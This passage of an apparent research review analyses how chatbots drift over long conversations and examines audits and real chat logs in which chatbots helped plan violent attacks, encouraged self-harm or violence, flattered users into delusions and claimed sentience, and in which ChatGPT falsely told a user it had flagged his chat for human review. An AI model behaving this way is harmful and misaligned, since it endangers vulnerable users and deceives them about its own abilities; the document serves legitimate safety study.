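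Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The fitted trend implies that the total fell by about 8 of those 20 points between the first two ratings, at turns 4 and 8. Some of the decline may reflect the natural course of the conversation, because a student who has already described losing homework and daydreaming in class may move on to other subjects while staying in the role.

Repeating the full description of the role slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Reminders triggered by a detected change worked no better overall than reminders at fixed times. The researchers suggest that a fixed schedule can intervene earlier, because a detector can respond only after the model has drifted.

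The best method slowed the decline by 87%. It used a separate monitor model, which compared the latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote specific instructions for the student's next reply. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its instructions were partly tailored to the test, and the gain might be smaller on aspects of the character that the judges did not rate. Even with this method, the average fell to 18.9 by the end.

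The reminders also provide some evidence that the drift doesn't happen only because the system prompt is too far back in the context. If it did, repeating the full role just before a reply should have brought the character back. The repetition raised the score by only 0.8 points on average over the next four turns, far less than the model had lost, and mostly paused the decline. The preceding conversation, including the model's own replies, may therefore pull the model away from the role even when the instructions are recent. The test is not decisive, because each reminder applied to a single reply and the judges rated two replies together.

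### Drift that reduces harm

Leins and colleagues treat drift as a failure because a simulated student is useful only if it keeps behaving like one. But if the assigned role is unpleasant, drift can make the replies less harmful. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this over much longer conversations. With the help of a language model, they wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every script three times, once with no assigned role, once told to be sarcastic, and once told to be cold and impersonal.

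A language model calibrated against human ratings scored all 90,000 replies on 7-point scales for harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathy and human-likeness. The user's messages were the same in every condition, so the researchers could compare each sarcastic or cold reply with the model's default reply at the same point in the same script.

The sarcastic instructions initially raised the harm score by 1.9 points in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and by 2.8 in Gemini. Over the conversation, the score fell by about 1.9 points in the first two models but by only 0.2 in Gemini. The average distance from the default across harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness fell from 2.8 to about 1.1 in GPT-4o-mini, but only from 3.80 to 3.65 in Gemini. Cold replies became warmer and more human-like in all three models but kept most of their initial distance from the default.

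In a separate test, the researchers assigned the models a harmful character. DeepSeek's service blocked all 100 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instructions every time. Gemini, which had also kept to the sarcastic role most consistently, complied all 100 times. That consistency would help a developer who assigns a suitable role, but it doesn't protect against an abusive one.

Drift towards the default can also defeat a legitimate purpose. Reani and colleagues point out that a user may want an impersonal assistant for medical or financial questions, because people may trust a warm, humanlike one too much. Both roles drifted towards the default faster in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment. For the cold role, the distance from the default shrank by 0.62 points in those subjects and by 0.29 in entertainment.

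This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models move away from the assistant role in therapy-like conversations, but Reani and colleagues measured distance from each model's default reply at the same point in the script. If the default replies also change during a conversation about mental health, a cold or sarcastic model's replies can become more like them without the model returning to its usual assistant character. The models also received only a sliding window of recent text, so the later replies don't show what happens when 100 user messages and their replies remain in the context.

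### Where conversations settle

*Attractor states* are another way to describe the direction of drift. The term comes from the study of physical systems, where an attractor is a state that a system tends to approach from many starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a June 2026 study, tested whether conversations between models also settle into characteristic patterns.

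The researchers had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences came mostly from style and approach. Debates between copies of the same model started in a similar region and then separated by model. They also separated when the researchers didn't assign sides, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them.

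They also gave each model a separation score, which is the average squared distance between the model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scored above 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of separate regions. But the score can never fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals both groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical distributions of final replies would score 2.

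A Gemini Flash model scored 4.08, which is clear evidence of separation, but four of the eight models compared scored below 2. A low score doesn't rule out a separate region, because the score also depends on how tightly the neighbour's replies are grouped. The repeated debates and those with neutral roles are therefore better evidence for attractors than the scores all being above 1.

When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which took on habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

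Attractors don't have to be harmful. The study cites an Anthropic report in which copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages in over 90% of their conversations with each other. That pattern is strange, but it gives no reason to expect dangerous advice. Two models can also reinforce each other's habits without the interruptions of a human user, who may change the subject or leave.

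### Length, repetition and content

These experiments suggest that length alone explains little of the change. In *ContextEcho*, real coding sessions changed most models' tone more than filler of the same length did. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, models lost accuracy mainly when the pieces of a task arrived over several turns rather than together.

Repetition has a clearer effect, at least for false claims. In the message-board experiment, false answers almost disappeared when the researchers removed all the repeated claims, but not when they removed only the most influential message. The Arizona results are consistent with this, although the study's design cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of length. Harmful replies also become more common as the number of harmful examples in the context grows. But a user doesn't always need repetition, since some chatbots in the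 RIT test abandoned an answer they had already checked after a nudge against it.

The content of a conversation can determine whether its length and repetition affect the model. Fifty repetitions had almost no effect on GPT-4o when the fact was familiar, but misleading persuasion left it with few correct answers on difficult exam questions. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations and much more in therapy-like conversations of similar length. Content also determines the direction of the change, because another message can restate an abusive role, correct a mistake or bring the model back to an ordinary task.

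No experiment appears to have varied the familiarity of the fact, the number of repetitions and the length of the conversation together. Researchers could take familiar and obscure facts, state a false claim about each one once or 20 times, and do this in short and long conversations. With the same final question in every condition, they could measure whether 20 repetitions lower accuracy more when the fact is obscure, and whether unrelated messages between the repetitions weaken the effect.

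## Audits of commercial chatbots by researchers posing as users

In an *audit*, researchers open accounts on a commercial chatbot, pose as ordinary users and count how often it gives harmful replies. They usually send a prepared script of messages, and people or another model then label the replies. For example, a researcher might register as a 13-year-old, insist for an hour that Sydney is Australia's capital, and check what the chatbot then writes in a school quiz. Audits test the whole product, including its system prompt, filters and age settings, whereas many experiments test only the model.

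Audits rarely include a control condition, so they can measure how often a product gives harmful replies to a particular script but can't identify which part of the script caused them.

### Two studies of ChatGPT, both with a figure of 53%

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) combined an audit of ChatGPT with a larger test of the model behind it, then GPT-4o. The group's researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. They prepared 20 prompts for each account, allowed up to two hours per conversation, and sometimes followed the chatbot's suggestions for what to ask next. When it refused a request, they could often get an answer by giving an innocent-sounding reason.

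For the larger test, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, which lets software use a model without the app. They labelled a reply harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and a second researcher checked the labels. By this standard, 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful.

All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Those 36 produced harmful replies in 89% of 720 attempts, while the other 24 produced none in 480. Random variation explains little of this pattern, although the researchers used a temperature of 1, which allows replies to vary. The overall rate of 53% depends mainly on which prompts were included. Some openly asked for help with self-harm, and others were factual questions that could come up in a health lesson. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Fake friend*, gives a rate of 66% for the prompts about eating disorders.

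In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, even though the researchers didn't try each one 20 times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. Earlier messages in each conversation or the researchers' persistence after a refusal could have had the same effect. The API test can't show how the model treats children, because almost none of the prompts mentioned the user's age.

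Later in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, CCDH published a second study, *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn explains in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the researchers sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each. Futurism reports that 63 of GPT-5's replies were harmful, again 53%. The figure for GPT-4o was 43%.

The coincidence has caused confusion, even within CCDH. Slides by its head of public affairs, Kaun (2026), attach the 43% to *Fake Friend*. The minutes of her talk, Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), then describe a rise from 43% to 53% on the same questions. The counts of replies show which figure belongs to which study:

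| Study | Model | Replies | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend* | GPT-4o | 1,200 | 53% (638) |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* | GPT-5 | 120 | 53% (63) |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* | GPT-4o | 120 | 43% |

GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies differed by ten points between the two studies, as large a gap as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the second study. Chance alone would also produce a gap at least that large in 15–20% of tests of this size if the two models were equally likely to give harmful replies and each reply were independent. The second study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 was safer.

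The models differed more in how often they offered to continue the conversation. According to Kaun, GPT-5 added a follow-up suggestion to 99% of its replies and GPT-4o to 9%. But in *Fake Friend*, 297 of GPT-4o's harmful replies contained such suggestions. That is about 25% of all 1,200 replies, even without counting suggestions in harmless ones. The studies must have differed in the version of GPT-4o, the prompts or the labelling, so their figures can't safely be compared.

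In response to *Fake Friend*, OpenAI said it was developing tools to detect signs of distress. It acknowledged in a statement to CBS News that some conversations "may start out benign or exploratory but can shift into more sensitive territory" (*ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*).

### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

CCDH and CNN then compared ten chatbots in *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026. They tested the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and that the 18 scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

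Each conversation escalated over four messages. The first two hinted at a violent intention, and the last two asked for practical help, such as information about a location or a weapon. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers ran every combination twice and collected 720 replies. That total matches 36 conversations per chatbot with two practical requests in each, or 72 replies per chatbot.

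Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, assisted in 100% of replies and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT assisted in 61% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of replies, while Anthropic's Claude refused in 68% and assisted in 31%.

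The researchers also recorded whether a chatbot discouraged the user. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* explains that this meant recognising the violent intention and warning about safety, morality or the law. Claude did so in 76% of its replies. All ten chatbots averaged 12%, so the other nine averaged about 5%.

Claude's rates for assistance and discouragement add up to 107%, so at least 7% of its replies, or about five of the 72, did both. Such a reply might warn that the user's questions suggest an attack and still say where to buy a knife. A reply can also sound cautious and still be unsafe. In one example from Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, Microsoft's Copilot remarked that it had to be careful and then gave detailed advice on rifles. CBS News reports that when the Associated Press reviewed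 the *Fake Friend* conversations, it found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then went into detail. A study that counts warnings as safe behaviour will therefore report a lower harmful-response rate than one that counts any usable help as harm.

The practical questions in *Killer Apps* could have come from people with ordinary reasons for asking, such as parents looking for school maps or hunters buying rifles. Only the first two messages made the danger apparent, so a chatbot did well if those messages changed its later answers. In the experiments on drift, the same dependence on context caused the problem. In a refusal quoted by Gizmodo, Claude gave the pattern of the user's questions as its reason. My AI's refusal in the Irish Examiner ruled out any information about buying guns, which may be a fixed rule for all users. To tell these kinds of refusal apart, researchers would have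 to ask the same practical questions after an innocent opening.

Gizmodo considered the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 replies per chatbot, a rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and probably more, because two replies from the same conversation are not independent. The order of the middle-ranking chatbots is therefore uncertain, but the margin of error is too small to explain the range from 31% to 100%.

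Most of the companies responded that their products had changed. Meta told reporters it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, and Microsoft said it had also made fixes. Google said the tests used an older model that no longer ran Gemini. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", according to the Irish Examiner, and said it had since strengthened its model's safeguards. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, pointed to its disclaimers.

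Google's objection about timing is fair, since the tests were three months old when the report appeared. But a newer model is not necessarily safer, and only repeating the test could show whether it is. CCDH said at the meeting recorded by Better Internet for Kids that it would also test the next generation of ChatGPT.

### Radicalisation by phase and by turn

A four-message conversation leaves little room for gradual change. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan studied longer conversations in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (July 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. With a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute, they collected about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots and AI companions (products that offer human-like conversation and relationships).

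The prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, each in three phases. In the *priming* phase, the simulated user has just come across extremist ideas. In *reinforcement*, the user already holds harmful beliefs, and in *behavioural escalation*, the user moves towards harmful action. Each system gave 180 replies, or about 20 for each combination of subject and phase. The researchers scored the risk of every reply from one to five.

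The average risk hardly changed from phase to phase. Dukić and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a chatbot should become more protective as its user gets closer to violence. Within conversations, however, risk increased. For the mainstream products, the average rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end.

A rise of half a point on a five-point scale is modest, and the final average was still in the lower part of the scale. The accumulated context may have caused the rise, but later prompts may also have been harder to answer safely. More extreme prompts did not raise the score in the comparison between phases, which gives some support to the first explanation. Asking the final question in a new conversation would be a better test.

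Chatbots also tended to keep the style of response they had adopted. One that began by sympathising with a grievance often kept sympathising, and few intervened more firmly later. This resembles Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on its later ones. Neither study could rule out that the user's messages kept the pattern going.

Among the riskier replies, the most common harm was support for a conspiracy theory, not direct incitement to violence. Many replies both corrected and validated the user. A filter that detects only calls to violence would miss most of these riskier replies, and a judge who sees one reply at a time may find little wrong with any of them. Dukić and colleagues argue that such harms accumulate over a conversation as the chatbot repeatedly confirms a grievance.

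The largest differences were between products. Arya, the chatbot of the alternative platform Gab, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180, compared with one in 30 for mainstream systems. Mainstream companions were riskier than general-purpose chatbots because they more often validated the user's feelings or views uncritically. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations while recognising where they might lead.

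### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after that date, so its audit had a baseline, which most audits lack. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that the nonprofit's researchers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, and that the reviewers included child psychiatrists and a paediatrician. In October, the researchers rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

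Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes a test of how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. The researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis response. The earlier version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of these cases, and the teen version did so in 23%. The share of replies that recommended a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%.

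With 201 prompts, a change in hotline numbers this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the replies were independent. But the comparison doesn't show what caused the change, because OpenAI introduced a new version of its rules for under-18s along with the teen product, and other changes to the model over the same months could also have had an effect.

Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. This is compatible with the much lower rate of 23% for hotline numbers if referrals to a doctor or therapist also counted. The 23% does not mean that the chatbot offered no help in the remaining 77% of cases.

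Some protections worked. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay. When a tester described symptoms of a dangerous eating disorder, it identified the physical risk and advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. However, TechRadar notes that it still wrote as if it had feelings and moods, although OpenAI had said it would discourage teenagers from treating the chatbot as a friend.

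The main dispute is about alerts to parents. The researchers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert during these sessions, but four alerts arrived in the broader testing, all from accounts with longer histories.

OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It had explained to Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive. According to a reply reported by Indiana Public Media, some, but not all, of the test accounts were within that period. The researchers had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for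 Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

OpenAI's objection weakens the result for the newest accounts but doesn't explain the results for the others. Engadget reports that OpenAI employees also review flagged messages before notifying parents, and that the company aims to do this within an hour. An alert about a message sent near the end of a session could therefore have been on time but arrived after the session ended. Repeating the test with accounts linked a day earlier, and waiting several hours for alerts, would resolve most of the dispute. The delay for newly linked accounts also matters because parents may assume that alerts work as soon as they link an account.

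OpenAI's objection is about the alerts and has little bearing on the hotline figures, which come from the chatbot's own replies. Engadget also notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests.

### What the differences between products suggest about design

Johnson and Huo attribute tipping to the attention mechanism that today's chatbots share. Yet in *Killer Apps*, assistance ranged from 31% to 100% across chatbots given the same scripts. Even if the mechanism makes harmful replies possible, how often they occur depends heavily on how each company trains its model and what it builds around the model.

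Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT. My AI refused more than half of the requests, while ChatGPT assisted with 61%. If the underlying model was similar, Snapchat's own instructions or filters probably caused the difference. But the two products may have used different versions of the model, and outsiders cannot check this.

Another design choice is whether a chatbot plays a character. Character.AI was the only chatbot in *Killer Apps* that actively encouraged violence, which it did seven times. In the tests it was playing a fighter from a Japanese comic series, so it was already outside the assistant role when the conversation began. Gizmodo described one case in which the notice that a filter had blocked the content appeared only after the harmful text. ISD's results for companions also suggest that giving a chatbot a character affects its output, although a companion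 can validate a user's views without playing a violent character.

Claude had the best results in both multi-product audits. The two organisations used different scripts and scoring, so a lucky match between one script and one product is unlikely to explain this. The results don't show which of Anthropic's choices was responsible. They also don't account for the drawbacks of caution, since a chatbot that refused every question about maps and knives would get a perfect score in *Killer Apps* but frustrate many harmless users.

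Perplexity's rate of 100% may partly reflect its purpose as a web search product. It is good at finding maps and shops, and its designers may expect short factual questions more than conversations in which an earlier message changes the meaning of a later one. The audit did not test this explanation.

### Why audit rates are not rates of harm among users

An audit estimates how often a chatbot gives a harmful reply when someone sends the scripted messages. Estimating how many users receive such replies also requires knowing how many people send messages like these, which the audit does not measure. CBS News cites an estimate of about 800 million ChatGPT users in mid-2025. If one in 10,000 of them sent a single prompt from the *Fake Friend* list, about 42,000 people would receive a harmful reply at the audit's rate of 53%. If only one in a million did, about 420 would.

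Even the 53% rate would apply only if users chose among the 60 prompts as evenly as the researchers did. If most users asked the milder questions, the rate could be far lower. A harmful reply also doesn't always lead to harm, because the reader may ignore it or already know what it says.

Audits can also underestimate the danger. Researchers posing as distressed teenagers follow a script for an hour or two, whereas a real user may return every night for months to a chatbot that stores notes about earlier conversations. A real user may also be less able than a researcher to recognise bad advice.

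## Records of real conversations that ended in harm

Audits record what chatbots write to researchers pretending to be in trouble. To learn what chatbots write to people who come to harm, outsiders need real conversations, and they depend on users or their families to share them. Most who have done so already believed that a chatbot had harmed them.

### The chat logs of 19 people

In March 2026 Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by their account the first in-depth study of such logs. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people. The researchers found the participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

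The logs range from 125 messages to more than 121,000, and one person's log makes up 31% of the total. To keep long logs from dominating the results, the researchers usually calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the 19 rates. Where the files identified the chatbot, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 12% from those with GPT-5, so the study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

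The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal intent" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7, or 9 for the most sensitive codes, counted as a match.

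To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of the messages. Given how often each side applied a code, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. This gives a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.566, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.613 on a related measure.

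Gemini mostly erred by applying codes that the human majority did not. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Many of the published rates are therefore probably too high, but the size of the overestimate varies widely by code. The last column of the table shows how many of Gemini's matches the human majority confirmed.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Matches that people confirmed |
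|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it did not have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is among the most reliable. Counting all chatbot messages together, instead of averaging across participants, raises it to about 24%. The figure for sycophancy as a whole is less certain, because the paper gives it as more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another, and because the figure includes the poorly confirmed code for grand significance. A typical sycophantic reply in these logs rephrased the user's idea, called it unique and then claimed it would have enormous consequences.

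Romantic and mystical themes often appeared together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The average covers all 19 logs, and some participants carried on a romance with the chatbot for long periods, so part of the increase reflects differences between participants' conversations.

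The paper also gives two counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15. The lower count matches a table that includes only participants with at least five such messages, which may explain the difference.

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

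When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

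The paper gives the rate of encouragement of violence as 17% in its main text but as a third in its introduction and chart. The chart's percentages include a small statistical adjustment, roughly equivalent to adding two cases. Removing it gives about 28 of 82 cases of encouragement and 14 of 82, or 17%, of discouragement, so the main text probably gives the discouragement rate by mistake.

Even the one-third figure is uncertain, because the researchers hand-checked the users' messages but not all the replies. In the validation sample, Gemini labeled ten chatbot messages as facilitating violence, and human reviewers confirmed only three. At that rate, only about eight of the 28 cases here would be correctly labeled. The rate may be higher here, since a reply to a violent message is more likely to concern real violence than a message flagged elsewhere in the logs. The cases also come from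 few people. Only two participants sent more than four violent messages, and only three sent more than four suicidal ones.

One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs show, as no audit can, that chatbots sent dangerous replies to people in real crises, but they don't show how those crises would have developed without the replies.

The study has no comparison group, which limits what can be concluded from almost every rate in it. If chatbots also flatter 80% of the time in harmless conversations, finding the same rate in these 19 logs would not help explain what caused the delusions. To learn which behaviours set harmful conversations apart, researchers would need logs from similar people who talked about similar subjects and stayed well. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot identify a delusional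 conversation.

### Allan Brooks and a million words of ChatGPT

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. *The New York Times* profiled Brooks, and he later gave his transcripts, which run to more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler analysed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

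Over nearly a month, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency and other government bodies. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. It also treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

Brooks eventually realised that none of this was true and told ChatGPT that the conversation needed to go to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether that was true, it said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

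ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. By then Brooks had completely changed his view of the delusion, but the chatbot still told him what he wanted to hear. This suggests that the problem went beyond one false belief, and that a user who challenges a chatbot may get a different reassuring falsehood.

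The exchange is also a confirmed example of a chatbot falsely claiming an ability, a behaviour that the Stanford labels measure poorly. Gemini labelled more than a third of chatbot messages as containing such claims, but people confirmed only five of the 14 they checked. Another user in Adler's account believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He later died in a confrontation with police.

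Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. After he objected, the next reply gave general information about chatbot errors and suggested that he mark bad answers with a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but saw no sign that anyone had examined the details.

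Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could recognise at least part of the pattern. But flags on a transcript alone don't show whether OpenAI was running the tools during the conversation, whether a warning reached anyone who could have stepped in, or how often the same tools would flag harmless conversations.

The transcripts are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, including how it described its own abilities, but weaker evidence of how it affected Brooks, because we can't know how that month would have gone for him without it.

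### What predicts the next harmful reply

With thousands of conversations, researchers can at least test what tends to come before a harmful reply. Johnson and Huo used 207,443 chatbot turns from the Stanford logs to test what their tipping formula implies for whole conversations. They used the Stanford labels to decide which turns were undesirable.

They report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a chatbot accepts Sydney as Australia's capital in 20% of its replies, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 would double the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The last column of the table applies each odds ratio to a starting probability of 20%.

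| Predictor of an undesirable chatbot turn | Odds ratio | 95% interval | A probability of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.7 | 3.5–6.4 | 54% |
| Undesirable user message just before | 2.7 | 1.7–4.2 | 40% |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 | 21% |

Johnson and Huo conclude that accumulated undesirable content matters most, the latest user message comes second, and length itself has no effect. The ranking of the first two depends on the units. The latest user message is either undesirable or not, but the share of undesirable content in the history can rise by any amount, and the paper's main text doesn't state what rise the 4.7 refers to. If it compares a history with no undesirable content to one that is entirely undesirable, a rise from 20% to 40% would multiply the odds by only 1.36, which is less than the effect of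 a single undesirable user message.

### Whether the 2025 paper predicted these results

Johnson and Huo say the results confirm three predictions they posted in April 2025, eleven months before the logs appeared. They predicted that undesirable content in the history brings tipping closer, that an undesirable user message is a strong trigger, and that the chatbot tends to stay undesirable once it has tipped.

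The main text of Johnson and Huo's April 2025 paper supports part of this claim. It states that output stays bad once it has turned bad, but this describes the words of one reply from a single attention head. Because the formula accepts any prompt, a reader could also infer that a prompt leaning towards bad content would bring the tipping point closer. The main text makes no prediction about successive turns, a user's latest message or the relative size of these effects.

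The April paper attributes tipping to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows. In its formula, when a reply is due to tip, every good word already in the prompt brings the tipping point one word closer. A long, harmless history should therefore, if anything, increase the risk. An odds ratio of about 1 for length doesn't support this part of the theory.

Johnson and Huo stated this more clearly in a February 2026 paper, a month before the logs appeared. They wrote that context leaning towards undesirable content makes tipping happen sooner and that such content reinforces itself. They were explaining the results of the *Fake Friend* audit, but the idea applies equally to the logs. It is not specific to their formula, since Wolf and colleagues' 2023 mixture model also implied that bad text in the context makes further bad text likely.

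### Lasting differences between users and topics

The share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation could predict the next reply without influencing it. Suppose half of all conversations are about a user's supposed cosmic powers, and the chatbot endorses a delusion in 60% of its replies there. The other half are about cooking, where the rate is 10%, and no reply in either kind of conversation affects the next. After a long stretch of conversation, the share of replies that endorse a delusion will be close to 60% or 10%, so a reader could tell from it which kind of conversation this is. The odds that the next reply endorses a delusion will be 13.5 times as high in the first kind as in the second.

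A single earlier reply is a weaker predictor, because delusional replies sometimes occur in the cooking conversations too. In this example, the odds after a delusional reply are only 3.3 times the odds after an ordinary one. Conversation length has no predictive value. The predictors therefore rank in the same order as in the published results, even though nothing accumulates in the example.

Johnson and Huo argue that their ordering rules out persistent topics as an explanation, because persistent topics would give the first two predictors about equal odds ratios. But persistent topics don't have to produce equal ratios. Johnson and Huo did adjust for the similarity between turns from the same participant, which makes the margins of error more realistic but doesn't remove lasting differences between users from the odds ratios.

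Their test of persistence is more robust because they shuffled the labels within each conversation 100 times, which kept the number of undesirable turns in each conversation the same. Undesirable chatbot turns followed one another more often in the real order than in any of the shuffled versions. The correlation between neighbouring turns was 0.09, compared with an average of −0.07 after shuffling. Differences between whole conversations cannot explain that gap, but a topic that comes up for 50 messages and then disappears could.

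Mehta and colleagues analysed the same logs and modelled each user with a separate baseline rate of delusional messages and separate strengths of influence. This makes lasting differences between people a less likely explanation for their finding that user and chatbot influence each other, though changes of topic within one person's logs could still explain it.

Both analyses also rely on labels that earlier messages may have biased. Gemini received the three preceding messages along with each message it labelled. It was instructed to use them only to clarify the meaning, but a delusional message from the user could still have led it to label an ambiguous reply as delusional. Neighbouring labels would then be more alike than the messages themselves. Researchers could measure this effect by relabelling a sample of replies without the earlier messages.

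### Recency, accumulation and length

These results appear to conflict with two other findings, but much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Lu and colleagues took measurements inside models and found that the latest user message predicted most of the position of the next reply. The Stanford study found that some harmful behaviours are associated with long conversations.

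| Analysis | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | What predicts how far a reply is from the usual assistant character? | Mainly the latest user message |
| Mehta and colleagues | How long does a delusional message affect later ones? | Briefly from user to chatbot, longer from the chatbot to itself |
| Johnson and Huo | What predicts whether the next chatbot turn is undesirable? | The history and the latest user message, but not length |
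| Moore and colleagues | How much conversation follows a message of a given kind? | More than twice as much after romantic messages |

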